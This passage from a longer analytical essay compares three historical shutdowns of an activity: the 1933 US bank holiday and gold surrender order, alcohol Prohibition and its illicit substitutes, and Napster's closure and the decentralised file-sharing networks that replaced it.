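A bank cut off from the clearing houses and Reserve Banks can still move money between its own customers and pay out the notes in its vault. But other banks will refuse its cheques because they cannot collect on them, and it cannot get more notes once the vault is empty. The authorities can therefore stop most banking by closing these institutions, even if some local banks stay open.

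### The state closures

The halt of 1933 began with state governors. On 14 February, Governor William Comstock closed Michigan's banks to prevent the failure of the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit. In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, Silber (2009) argues that the closure set off the panic Comstock wanted to avoid, because it confirmed people's fears about the banks and depositors across the country rushed to withdraw cash. The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly denied that they would follow, but Maryland closed its banks on 25 February. Currency in circulation rose by about a third, from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March. A partial halt that people expect to spread can thus make them rush to act before it reaches them.

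Historians' counts of the states that had closed their banks by early March range from about half to thirty-five. According to Silber, part of the confusion comes from states that avoided the word "holiday". Indiana instead let its banks limit withdrawals to a tenth of one per cent. The most detailed tally, an Associated Press list for 4 March that includes the District of Columbia, shows banks closed in 28 places, partly or mostly closed in 10, and limiting withdrawals in the other 11. Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holiday of 1933* counts closures and restrictions together to reach thirty-seven states. At least two banks in New York City ignored the governor's holiday and stayed open.

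New York's big banks had not wanted to close either. Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, found that they held enough cash and easily saleable assets to cover almost all their deposits. But the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost 61 per cent of its gold between 1 February and 4 March. Foreign and American depositors expected Franklin Roosevelt, the incoming president, to lower the dollar's value, so they were demanding gold. After the Chicago Reserve Bank refused to help, the New York Reserve Bank and the city's clearing-house banks jointly asked the governor for a bank holiday, and on 4 March all twelve Reserve Banks stayed shut.

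### The national holiday

Roosevelt took office that day. Silber dates the proclamation that closed the banks to Sunday, 5 March, but the document is dated Monday, 6 March, when the national closure began. The proclamation suspended all banking transactions for four days, and Roosevelt extended it on 9 March. In earlier panics banks had stopped paying out cash, but nobody had halted the country's whole payments system.

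Roosevelt relied for legal authority on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that gave the president powers over foreign exchange, gold and hoarding. It was doubtful whether the law allowed a president to close American banks in peacetime. Congress removed the doubt on 9 March by passing the Emergency Banking Act, which approved the closure retroactively.

The act also gave officials several ways to deal with the banks before letting them reopen. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, could put a weak one under a conservator. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, could supply a bank with capital by buying its preferred stock. The Reserve Banks could issue new notes backed by a bank's ordinary loans and securities instead of gold, an idea Roosevelt's advisers took from the emergency notes of 1914.

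No bank could reopen without a licence from the Treasury. Licensed banks in the twelve cities with Reserve Banks opened on Monday, 13 March. Those in other cities with clearing houses followed on Tuesday, and banks in smaller places from Wednesday. By the time a small-town bank reopened, the larger banks that cleared its cheques were already working. The Treasury also told banks to refuse withdrawals they believed were for hoarding.

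For many customers the holiday lasted much longer than a week. When the first round of licensing ended on 12 April, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed.

### Scrip and other substitutes

The most useful substitute was the cash that people had withdrawn before Roosevelt closed the banks, which the proclamation did not stop them from spending. But those who had kept trusting their banks and left their money in them were short of notes. In many places clearing houses, town governments and employers issued scrip, paper that they promised to exchange for real money later. Shopkeepers sold on credit, and some people paid with postage stamps or streetcar tokens.

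The New York clearing house also printed scrip, but according to Wigmore, Treasury Secretary William Woodin decided not to let anyone issue it. The new Federal Reserve notes took its place. Scrip worked best where people knew and trusted the issuer, so it was a poor way to pay a supplier in another state. Much of it was local and short-lived, which makes its total volume hard to estimate.

### Why depositors brought their money back

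Officials feared that people would empty the banks as soon as they reopened. Instead, depositors queued to put cash back in. Silber's weekly currency figures give an idea of how fast they did it, if all of the increase after 8 February counts as hoarded cash:

| Date in 1933 | Currency in circulation | Share of the hoarded cash returned |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | $5.47 billion | – |
| 8 March | $7.25 billion | 0% |
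| 15 March | $6.98 billion | 15% |
| 22 March | $6.32 billion | 52% |
| 29 March | $6.07 billion | 66% |
| 12 April | $5.86 billion | 78% |

More than half of the hoarded cash was back within two weeks of the first reopenings. Silber attributes this to what was in effect a full guarantee of deposits. The new notes let a Reserve Bank supply a reopened bank with as much cash as its depositors demanded. The Reserve Banks hesitated to lend against risky assets, so on 11 March Woodin passed on Roosevelt's promise to ask Congress to cover their losses. The public did not know about that promise, but newspapers were already reporting bankers' opinion that the government was now morally obliged to protect deposits in any bank it allowed to reopen.

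The stock market offers some support. The Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 15.34 per cent on 15 March, the Exchange's first day of trading since 3 March. Some of that could have been ordinary price movement that had built up over the break, so Silber divided the rise, 14.27 per cent in logarithmic terms, by the normal variation over eight trading days, 2.48 × √8. The result, about 2.03, is just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is good evidence that investors welcomed something about that week, but it cannot separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the rest of Roosevelt's programme.

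An older explanation credits bank supervision. Roosevelt said in a radio address on 12 March that only sound banks would reopen, so depositors could take a licence as proof that inspectors had checked their bank. But the inspectors had about a week to judge thousands of banks. Wigmore quotes officials of the New York Reserve Bank who complained that it was "not humanly possible" to appraise some banks accurately. The historian Frederick Lewis Allen thought people might have panicked again if they had realised this.

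Supervision still deserves some credit. Officials kept more than four thousand banks shut, and only 154 banks closed during the rest of 1933, far fewer than in previous years. The guarantee also gave the Reserve Banks a reason to be selective, because they would have to support any bank that reopened. The New York Reserve Bank's directors asked the Treasury to license banks only with their approval. Silber's account is more convincing for the first two weeks, since depositors who expected the government to cover their losses had little reason to care how thoroughly banks had been inspected. Keeping the weakest banks closed probably did more to make the guarantee affordable than to reassure depositors.

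Wigmore prefers a third explanation, that calm returned because the government banned private dealings in gold, controlled foreign exchange and then devalued the dollar. The ban and the controls took effect at once and may well have stopped the large depositors who had been draining New York's gold. Devaluation began on 18 April, when nearly four-fifths of the hoarded notes had already come back, so it was too late to explain their return.

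### The order to surrender gold

On 5 April Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in their gold to the Federal Reserve by 1 May, in exchange for other money at the official price of $20.67 an ounce. They could keep up to $100 worth each, as well as rare coins and gold for uses such as dentistry. The maximum penalty was a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

The order to surrender gold was much harder to enforce than the bank holiday. Officials could tell whether a bank was open, and they could inspect its books, but they had no list of the people who kept gold coins at home. Disobedience also proved profitable. The government raised the price of gold to $35 an ounce in early 1934, so anyone who had surrendered an ounce the previous spring missed a gain of 69 per cent. However, every coin surrendered reduced the amount in private hands, since a holder could not keep a copy.

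No reliable figure exists for the share of private gold that people surrendered, because nobody knew how much they had. Official estimates of the coins in circulation included coins that owners had lost, melted down or carried abroad without record. The Federal Reserve's holdings had recovered to more than $3.4 billion by May, about their level before the crisis, but that total does not separate household gold from gold from banks. The New York Reserve Bank's gold more than doubled between 4 and 31 March, before Roosevelt issued the order, and some of that increase came from other Reserve Banks.

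Households that ignored the order to turn in their gold coins did the banks little harm. Banks had stopped paying out gold a month before the order, so these households could keep the coins they had but could not withdraw more.

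## The prohibition of alcohol in the United States

Alcohol is much easier to replace than gold coins, because yeast will produce it from almost any sugary liquid. The federal government banned the liquor trade, first as a war measure and then, from January 1920, under a constitutional amendment. The ban closed the legal industry almost completely, but illegal producers replaced much of the supply within a few years. The ban lasted until December 1933.

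Much of the evidence on enforcement comes from the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931). President Herbert Hoover had appointed the Commission, usually called the Wickersham Commission after its chairman. According to the editors' note to Hoover's message on the report (1931), the White House's advance summary emphasised the Commission's opposition to repeal, so the commissioners had little reason to exaggerate the failures they described.

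### From war measure to constitutional amendment

Congress first restricted alcohol to help the war effort. In May 1917 it banned sales to soldiers. From September, the Food Control Act banned distilling or importing spirits for drinking, to save grain, and let the president limit the strength and output of beer and wine. Dealers could still sell the spirits they already had in stock. The Wartime Prohibition Act became law on 21 November 1918, ten days after the armistice. It banned making beer and wine after 1 May 1919 and selling any liquor after 30 June. Both bans were to last until the army had demobilised.

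By then a permanent ban was close. The states had ratified the Eighteenth Amendment by 16 January 1919, and it took effect a year later. It outlawed making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting "intoxicating liquors" for drinking, but left Congress to define the term. In October 1919 Congress passed the National Prohibition Act, or Volstead Act, which set the limit at half a per cent of alcohol by volume, although brewers had expected beer of moderate strength to stay legal.

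Federal law did not forbid buying a drink. People could also keep lawfully acquired liquor at home for their families and guests, and they had months of warning to stock up. Closing the breweries could not affect these private supplies.

### How completely the legal trade closed

Brewers and distillers were easy to find. Since 1862 every one of them had worked under a federal licence and filed detailed records, because for many years the government drew more than a quarter of its revenue from liquor. Brewing had also become more concentrated, as large firms bought or outcompeted small local ones.

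The historian Jack Blocker gives the main figures for the closure in *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, an essay from 2006 that Skeptic magazine later reprinted:

| Part of the legal trade | Before | During Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Breweries making full-strength beer | 1,300 (1916) | None (1926) |
| Wineries | 318 (1914) | 27 (1925) |
| Federal tax revenue from spirits | $365 million (1919) | Under $13 million (1929) |
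| Federal tax revenue from beer and wine | $117 million (1919) | Almost nothing (1929) |

The number of distilleries fell by 85 per cent, and most of those left made industrial alcohol. The number of wholesalers fell by 96 per cent and legal retailers by 90 per cent. These comparisons span about a decade, so they do not show how many plants shut in the first month. The legal deadlines give a better idea of the speed. Production of spirits for drinking stopped in 1917, and production of full-strength beer was due to stop in 1919.

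Some brewers survived by changing products. Coors made porcelain and malted milk. Anheuser-Busch, according to Fortune, sold soft drinks, ice cream, refrigerator cabinets and Bevo, a "near beer" weak enough to be legal. Experience with earlier local bans helped. Hernández (2016), in *Adaptation and Survival in the Brewing Industry during Prohibition*, followed 1,300 breweries and found that those that had already lost customers when nearby counties went dry were 12 per cent more likely to survive. Even so, half of the country's breweries never reopened.

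Nearly all commercial liquor passed through control points, and nearly all of those points complied, so c and r in the rough estimate were both close to 1. But drinkers had relied on licensed plants because these were cheap and convenient. Unlike an airliner, which needs a long runway, a distiller can work in a shed.

### How illegal supply replaced it

Reports of substitution began early. In September 1921 a British journal article, *The Prohibition Issue* (1921), relayed claims that home brewing and illicit stills were rampant and prices outrageous. The Wickersham Commission thought that violations were still fairly small then but soon grew quickly, as lawbreakers gained experience and learned how little the government could do.

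By 1926 the main source of illegal liquor was industrial alcohol, according to Lincoln Andrews, the Treasury official then in charge of enforcement. Factories needed alcohol to make dyes, fuels and many other products, so Congress had to allow this use. Distillers needed a permit and worked with a government inspector present, and from 1928 each plant had an annual quota. Much of the alcohol then had to be denatured (mixed with chemicals that make it unfit to drink).

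Controls on distillers worked fairly well, since by 1930 fewer than thirty companies made all the legal industrial alcohol in about fifty plants. Most diversion happened later in the supply chain. Some industries needed alcohol that was only lightly denatured (treated to make it undrinkable). A skilled chemist could make it drinkable again, and officials found it hard to trace once a permit holder had sold it. Independent denaturing plants also supplied bootleggers until the government eliminated most of these plants. Even after these reforms, the Director of Prohibition estimated that bootleggers diverted 9 million proof gallons (gallons of liquid that is half alcohol) in the year to June 1930, and a statistician put the amount at 15 million. These estimates equal roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the 147 million gallons of spirits on which distillers paid tax in 1913.

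Prescriptions were easier to control. A doctor who wanted to prescribe liquor needed a permit and had to use government forms. From 1921 the law allowed each doctor only 100 prescriptions in ninety days, and each patient no more than a pint of spirits every ten days. A doctor who used the full allowance could supply only about fifty gallons of whisky a year. Some drug stores bought books of forms that doctors had already signed, and others sold bootleg liquor alongside their legal stock, but prescriptions remained a minor source. The limits also angered honest doctors, and the Commission recommended abolishing the fixed quotas because it thought this resentment hurt enforcement more than the quotas helped it.

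Smugglers had nearly 19,000 miles of coast and border to choose from. When Andrews took over in 1925, 280 men were patrolling the borders with Canada and Mexico, or about one for every 24 miles even if all had been on duty day and night. At sea, supply ships waited outside the three-mile limit and transferred their cargo to small, fast boats. A smuggling organisation could make a profit if one boatload in five got through. After the federal services began working together at Detroit, smugglers moved to other parts of the river.

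The most promising control point for smuggled whisky was in Canada, whose government stopped clearing liquor for export to the United States in July 1930. Exporters already had ways around this. In the five years to 1929, declared whisky exports from Canada to St Pierre and Miquelon, a small group of French islands off Newfoundland, had nearly quadrupled, to more than the islanders could have drunk.

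Beer is bulky and hard to smuggle far, but the makers of near beer could produce real beer locally. Many brewed ordinary beer and then removed the alcohol, so an employee only had to run a hose into the barrels from a tank of beer that still contained it. The government did not keep inspectors at these plants all the time. If it revoked a brewery's permit, inspectors lost the right to enter without a search warrant, and they could seldom get the evidence for a warrant without entering. Smaller "alley breweries" made beer in cellars from wort, the liquid that brewers ferment. Anyone could legally sell wort because it contains no alcohol.

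By 1930 illicit distilling had overtaken industrial alcohol as the main source. Federal officers seized 2,375 stills in 1913 and about six times as many in 1929. Including state seizures, the 1929 total was at least 28,000. Such figures depend on how hard officers search as well as on how many stills exist, but the Commission believed that seizures left at least as many stills running as before. The larger stills quickly earned back their cost, and their owners treated seizures as a business expense. They paid their workers' fines, supported the families of those in prison and rehired them on release.

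Raw materials might have been a better place to intervene. Illicit distillers relied heavily on corn sugar. Its output rose sixfold between 1919 and 1929, although the Commission could identify few legitimate uses for it. The Volstead Act did not regulate corn sugar, and a ban would have affected legal buyers too. Growers and manufacturers of such ingredients also had a financial interest in weak enforcement.

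The government largely gave up policing home production. The Volstead Act made an exception for "nonintoxicating" cider and fruit juice for use at home, and some federal courts held that the half-per-cent limit did not apply to them, so a jury would have had to decide in each case whether a family's wine was intoxicating. Grape growers profited by selling concentrate that customers could ferment. Home brewing and distilling remained illegal, but agents could rarely prove either without searching a house. Home-made drink was often poor, and by 1930 many city dwellers had stopped brewing because whisky was cheap and less trouble.

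Tighter control of one source made the others more attractive. The Commission attributed the decline in diverted industrial alcohol after 1926 to better regulation and to new methods that made illicit distilling cheap. Officials had partly succeeded in controlling the industrial alcohol trade, which had about fifty plants, and customers turned to illicit distillers, who had tens of thousands of stills.

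### Agents and courts

The federal Prohibition service had 1,512 enforcement staff in 1920 and 2,836 in 1930, not counting the Coast Guard and customs officers who worked against smuggling. Nobody knows how many people made alcohol, but almost any household could. There were about 30 million households in 1930, which meant one enforcement employee for every 10,500 households.

Many of these employees were unsuited to the work. In 1920 most agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year, and bootleggers could easily offer more. In 1921 the turnover of enforcement staff was 96 per cent. When the staff had to take a civil service examination in 1927, 59 per cent of those who sat it failed. By June 1930 the service had dismissed 1,604 people, about one for every eleven appointments, for causes that included bribery, extortion and theft.

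The Anti-Saloon League, the lobby that had led the campaign for Prohibition, had expected state and local police to do most of the enforcement. The amendment gave the states power to enforce the ban but did not oblige them to use it. New York repealed its own prohibition law in 1923, and Montana, Wisconsin and Massachusetts had followed by 1930. Federal agents then had to deal with every speakeasy, or illegal bar, in some of the country's largest cities.

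Federal courts were not ready for so many small cases. Convictions under the Volstead Act rose from 17,962 in the year ending June 1921 to 37,018 five years later. To clear the backlog, prosecutors offered light penalties in exchange for guilty pleas, and by 1930 these pleas accounted for more than eight-ninths of convictions. Across the federal courts, 41.4 per cent of convictions led to some form of imprisonment, but in three congested urban districts the share was between 3.9 and 6.3 per cent. Even so, liquor offenders made up more than a third of the long-term prisoners in the five main federal prisons.

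State courts could be even more lenient. In St Louis, 486 defendants in liquor cases pleaded guilty or lost at trial in 1926, and four of them went to prison.

### How much Americans drank

Nobody recorded sales of illegal liquor, so economists have to infer consumption from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), used statistics on mortality, mental health and crime, including deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness. They estimated that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to about 60 to 70 per cent of that level over the next several years. Consumption just after repeal was almost the same as in the last years of Prohibition.

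The indicators are imperfect measures of drinking. When heavy drinkers stop, cirrhosis deaths fall fairly soon because a damaged liver can partly recover, but new heavy drinkers may take years or decades to die of the disease. Cirrhosis figures can therefore understate a later rise in drinking. Arrests also depend on policing, and deaths from alcohol poisoning also depend on the quality of the liquor. But the Commission, which looked at much of the same evidence in 1931, also found that drinking fell sharply and then rose steadily to a level still below the earlier one.

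If c and r were close to 1, Miron and Zwiebel's figures imply that substitution (s) was about 30 per cent at first and 60 to 70 per cent later, far more than on New Street in 1914. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the ban caused the whole fall in drinking and counts liquor from old private cellars as substitution.

What people drank also changed. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Mark Thornton (1991) reported that the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent and that of spirits by 270 per cent. Thornton's explanation is that avoiding detection is the largest cost of selling an illegal product, and a bottle of whisky is much easier to hide than the same amount of alcohol in beer. Thornton also says that Americans drank more spirits than before Prohibition, but Blocker found that consumption of spirits rebounded sharply without reaching its earlier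 level.

Blocker argues more broadly that Prohibition reduced drinking for a long time. Before the ban, annual consumption had reached 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol per person of drinking age. Just after repeal, when tax records resumed, it was 1.2 gallons, and it did not pass the old peak until the early 1970s. The 1.2-gallon figure probably understates drinking, because tax records miss bootleg liquor. Some of the drop may also be due to the Depression, which had left people with less to spend. The better evidence for Blocker's argument is that consumption was still only about 2 gallons in the prosperous 1950s.

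Miron and Zwiebel, by contrast, found that drinking returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level in the decade after repeal. The two accounts may differ partly because Blocker compares later years with a peak in drinking.

Later work is more sceptical that the ban caused the fall. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) found that state prohibition laws had little effect on cirrhosis deaths, but that federal measures before 1920 may have contributed to their decline. Deaths, hospital admissions and arrests had begun to fall steeply in the late 1910s. This weakens the case that the Volstead Act caused the fall more than the case that the halt as a whole did, because the wartime restrictions had begun in 1917.

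Most of the evidence suggests that Americans drank considerably less in the first years of Prohibition and somewhat less for the rest of the period, though it is uncertain how much of the later reduction was due to the law. Prohibition did not make Americans abstain, and it lost much of its early effect within a few years. It also enriched criminals and overloaded the courts. Still, the common claim that it simply failed is too strong. Wayne Hall's *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* (2010) likewise rejects the idea that the American experience shows that every alcohol ban must fail, and argues that partial bans have brought large health benefits with acceptable drawbacks.

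### Supply, demand and consent

Virginia and Kansas help separate the effects of diffuse supply from those of weak public support, because both had chosen prohibition before the federal government imposed it and both enforced it seriously. Virginia's own enforcement service worked closely with an unusually capable federal administrator. Yet arrests for drunkenness in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years, and the supply of liquor kept growing. A federal survey of Kansas in 1930 rated enforcement as fairly normal in 101 of its 105 counties, but bad or at most fair in those with the main cities. Evidently, even willing officials could not shut off the supply. The comparison is imperfect, because city dwellers often supported the law less than their neighbours did, and liquor also came in by road from other states.

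Elsewhere, officials had obvious places to intervene but did not. Hotels and nightclubs stood at fixed addresses, and many speakeasies were barely disguised. Some tourist towns let visitors drink because local businesses insisted on it. Well-known bars stayed open usually because of corruption or because the public did not want the police to close them, rather than because supply was diffuse.

Without persistent demand nobody would have built a still, but demand alone does not defeat a halt. Depositors in March 1933 badly wanted their money, and the banks stayed shut because few people had another way to get it. Miron suggests that drinkers may have been willing to pay higher prices, that the ban may have made alcohol more tempting, or that bootleggers could evade the law so cheaply that prices did not rise much. The data gave some support to the last explanation, which would make easy supply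 more important than unusually persistent demand. Thornton's price figures are evidence against it, at least for beer. The Commission found in 1931 that good whisky was available almost everywhere at a price that people of means could afford, while poorer people often had to settle for bad or even poisonous liquor.

It is hard to judge public consent to Prohibition from the state of the bars. Blocker notes that many voters supported Prohibition to control other people's drinking and kept drinking themselves. The Volstead Act was also stricter than many of them had expected. But in 1928 the country elected Hoover, who supported the ban, over Al Smith, who opposed it. This suggests that years of open violation had not yet turned most voters against the law, though the evidence is weak because the election was about more than alcohol and many Protestants distrusted Smith for being a Catholic.

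Blocker attributes repeal mainly to the Depression. By 1932 the most persuasive arguments for it were about jobs and tax revenue, and a government could collect taxes far more easily from licensed breweries and distilleries than from people with hidden stills.

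## Napster and the file-sharing networks that followed

Unlike bootleggers, who had to make or smuggle every gallon they sold, a computer user can give away a song and still have it, and the extra copy costs almost nothing. In 1999 an American company called Napster made this copying easy for anyone with an internet connection. Record companies sued it, and its free service ended in July 2001. The halt came from a lawsuit against one firm rather than an emergency order to an industry. The episode still allows a comparison of similar activity with and without a central control point, because other programs soon did much the same job without one.

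### How Napster worked

Napster's users traded MP3 files, a compressed format that let them copy songs from a CD and send them quickly over the internet. The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (2001), an appeal-court decision in the record companies' case, describes how a song got from one user to another:

1. A user installed Napster's free program, MusicShare, and registered a name and password.
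2. The program checked a folder of MP3 files on the user's computer and sent the file names, but not the music, to Napster's servers.
3. The servers combined these names into an index of the files on all the computers connected at that moment.
4. Someone who wanted a song typed in its title or the artist, and a server looked for those words in the index.
5. The server gave the searcher's computer the internet address of a computer that had the file.
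6. The two computers connected directly and the searcher's computer copied the file.

Napster's servers handled every search, but the music files did not pass through them. One company ran all of the servers, which numbered about 150 according to *DMCA Ruling*, a copy of an earlier decision in the case posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. If the company switched them off, the songs would stay on millions of hard drives, but users could no longer find one another through Napster. The company could also close any user's account for any reason.

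### The case against Napster

The record companies sued Napster in December 1999, when it was still small. The research firm Media Metrix counted 1.1 million users in February 2000 and 6.7 million in August, according to Deseret News' *Napster software application usage soars 500* (2000). On 26 July 2000 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the companies' music. The appeal court suspended the order while it considered the case, so the headline of ABC News' *Napster Shut Down* (2000) was premature.

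Napster kept growing for another seven months. ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps* cites Media Metrix's count of 26.4 million home users in 14 countries at the peak in February 2001, including 13.6 million in the United States. Patel had mentioned a forecast of 70 million users by the end of 2000. That forecast may have included everyone who had registered by then, whereas Media Metrix counted people who used the program at home in a given month.

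In February 2001 the appeal court largely agreed with Patel. Napster was probably liable for contributory infringement, because it helped users copy music after the record industry had told it about more than 12,000 infringing files. It was also probably liable for vicarious infringement, because it could police its index and had a financial interest in not doing so, since more music attracted more users and its future revenue depended on them. But the court refused to hold Napster liable merely because people could use its technology to break the law. This left an opening for companies that could not see or control what their users copied.

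*The death spiral of Napster begins* dates Patel's revised order to 5 March 2001. The order gave Napster 72 hours to remove any song on the record companies' lists. Napster began to filter its index by file name, and according to InternetNews' *Napster Use Plummets* (2001), the average number of songs each user shared immediately fell from 172 to 71. Some listed songs still got through because users spelled the names differently. Napster then installed a filter that recognised recordings by their sound, and switched off transfers while its engineers worked on it.

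On 11 July Patel ordered Napster to keep them off. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* reports that the new filter blocked 99.4 per cent of the listed music, which Patel considered insufficient. *A&M Records v. Napster* (Beezer, 2002), the appeal court's later decision, quotes Patel's standard as "to get it down to zero". Napster's lawyer objected that no engineer could achieve that. The standard was harsh, but the remaining 0.6 per cent mattered. If the filter missed copies at random, a song with 1,000 copies online would still have about six available, enough for anyone to find it.

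The appeal court also suspended the July order, but upheld it in 2002. Napster could have restarted with its new filter in the meantime, but the threat of damages probably made that too risky. The University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services* says Napster eventually settled for about $26 million and declared bankruptcy.

Switching off the transfers was technically easy, but it took the record companies about nineteen months to make it happen. Fourteen months in, Napster's American home audience was roughly twelve times its February 2000 level. A control point is of limited use in an emergency if its owner can keep operating while contesting the order in court.

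### Where the users went

Many people had left Napster before it closed. Between February and June 2001, the number of home users in the 14 countries in ClickZ's figures fell by 31 per cent, to 18.3 million, and the total time they spent on it fell by 65 per cent. The average user's time therefore halved, from about four hours a month to two.

Some of them were already trying other services. ClickZ also reports weekly visits by American home users to five file-sharing websites. Between late May and mid-July, Napster's site lost about 1.45 million weekly visitors, while Kazaa, BearShare, Audiogalaxy and iMesh together gained about 570,000, or about 40 per cent of that loss. These figures are only a rough measure of how many people switched, because one person could visit several sites, and someone who had installed a program did not need to visit its website again.

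The record industry's lawyers also targeted Audiogalaxy, Kazaa and iMesh. EFF (2008) describes how LimeWire, Morpheus and Kazaa displaced the first replacements for Napster and then lost users to eDonkey and BitTorrent.

### How later networks scattered the index

Gnutella, the technology behind Morpheus, had no central server. Each computer stayed connected to a few others and sent them its searches. Those computers checked their own files and passed the search on, up to a set number of steps. If every computer had four connections and a search traveled seven steps, it could reach at most 4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 + 972 + 2,916 = 4,372 computers. The method created a lot of traffic and could miss a rare song stored too many steps away. But shutting down one computer removed only that computer's files and connections.

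Kazaa and Grokster used a compromise called FastTrack. The software turned some users' more powerful computers into "supernodes", which kept temporary indexes of the files on computers connected to them and forwarded searches to other supernodes. This made searching more efficient, but the index was still spread across machines that neither company owned.

BitTorrent separated finding a file from copying it. A small "torrent" file describes a film or album and directs the user's program to a tracker, a server that lists the computers that have it. The program then fetches different pieces from many of these computers at once, while sending out the pieces it already has. Websites such as The Pirate Bay collected torrent files so that people could search them. These sites were weak control points. They did not store the films, so anyone could build a replacement without collecting the films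 again, and many rival sites listed the same material.

New programs also took little work to write. EFF notes that BitTorrent was largely the spare-time work of one unemployed developer, and in 2008 it thought most computer science undergraduates could write a file-sharing program within weeks. EFF was campaigning against the record industry's tactics and may have exaggerated a little, but new programs kept appearing.

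### What the Grokster ruling could stop

Film studios and record companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, the distributor of Morpheus. Two lower courts sided with the distributors because the companies had no central server, so they did not know which files people were copying and could not stop the copying. The Supreme Court overturned that result in June 2005. The opinion by Souter (2005), in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.*, held that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement.

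The evidence of intent was strong. Both companies had courted Napster's former users, and StreamCast had drafted an advertisement asking where those users went "when the lights went off". Neither company had tried to filter out infringing files. Both sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more.

The ruling gave copyright owners legal grounds to sue businesses that encouraged copying. Some other companies, including iMesh, BearShare and Kazaa, agreed under legal pressure to filter their networks. According to EFF, unfiltered programs quickly overtook them.

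The ruling could not stop people from using the software they already had. Souter noted that users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the programs, which could go on exchanging files without the distributors' help. The ruling also did not make developers liable for releasing a similar program if they did not promote infringement, even if they knew that some users would break the law.

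The justices disagreed about whether the law should go further. In an earlier case, the Court had protected video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg doubted that Grokster had shown any comparable use. Justice Stephen Breyer replied that about 10 per cent of the files on its network appeared to be lawful, close to the 9 per cent of recording that was authorised in the video case, and that lawful uses were likely to grow. A stricter rule would have made more developers of file-sharing programs liable, but it might also have deterred people from building useful technology.

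### Suing the users

The record industry had already begun suing individuals. Investigators for its trade association, the RIAA, used the same file-sharing programs as ordinary users to find people offering its members' songs, and recorded their internet addresses. The RIAA's lawyers then forced internet providers to name the customers behind those addresses.

The first 261 lawsuits came on 8 September 2003. By EFF's count, the total had reached 7,437 by the end of 2004 and 16,087 a year later. In April 2007 the RIAA acknowledged more than 18,000. EFF's figure of at least 30,000 also includes people the industry had threatened or settled with.

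Most defendants settled for between $3,000 and $11,000. More than 20 million Americans were using file-sharing software in early 2004, so even 30,000 cases meant about one for every 670 users over four years. At $3,000 per settlement, the expected cost to each user over those four years was about $4.50. People who shared large collections probably ran a higher risk, and frightening news reports may have mattered more than the odds. In 2007, for instance, a jury ordered Jammie Thomas to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, though the judge later threw out the verdict.

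Music downloading seems to have declined after the lawsuits, though probably by less than surveys suggested. In telephone surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell by about half, from 29 per cent in spring 2003 to 14 per cent that November and December. But people who had just heard about the lawsuits had a reason to lie. The Pew Research Center (2004) also cites data from comScore, which monitored people's computers instead of asking them. These data also showed a decline, but it was much smaller for three of the four programs. Between November 2002 and November 2003, the number of users fell by 15 per cent for Kazaa, 25 per cent for WinMX, 9 per cent for BearShare and 59 per cent for Grokster.

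A follow-up report from the Pew Charitable Trusts found that downloading had recovered somewhat by February 2004 but remained well below its peak. The monitoring firm BigChampagne, whose data record labels used, counted an average of 8.9 million people on file-sharing networks at any one time in June 2005 and 9.35 million in 2007. These figures show that the lawsuits did not end file sharing. EFF cites them as proof that the lawsuits failed, but file sharing might have grown faster without the lawsuits.

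*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reviews other studies of pressure on users. Legal threats in the United States made people less inclined to share files, but most of the music remained available. In Sweden, a law that made it easier to take file sharers to court raised music sales by 36 per cent for six months, but sales returned to normal once enforcement eased. A study of similar measures in six countries found no gain in cinema revenue.

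### Blocking piracy sites in the United Kingdom

In their own study, Danaher and colleagues examined British court orders that required six internet providers, with 98 per cent of the market, to block their customers' access to certain sites. This measure did not require suing anyone who copied a film. The sites stayed online, and customers could still reach them through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

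The courts blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in November 2013 and a further 53 in November 2014. Nearly everyone in the country faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group to study. Instead, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them. If the heavy users changed their habits more after a block than the others did, the block was a likely cause.

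A market-research firm supplied the data by monitoring the computers of paid volunteers for about three months before and after each wave. For 2014 the researchers had records of 24,620 individuals, but for each earlier wave they received only averages for ten groups of users, for privacy reasons.

| Wave | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
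| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Down 80–95% | Up for torrent sites | No lasting effect |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Down 80–90% | Down for file-storage sites, but not for torrent sites | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Down 88% | Down | Up 7–12% |

After the 2012 block, people mainly went to other torrent sites, and some used VPNs. Blocking many sites at once had a different result, which Danaher and colleagues attribute to the trouble of finding and learning to use a new site. Fear of the law is a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced piracy of every kind, and in 2013 visits fell only for sites that stored films. People often found those films through links on other sites, several of which were among those blocked.

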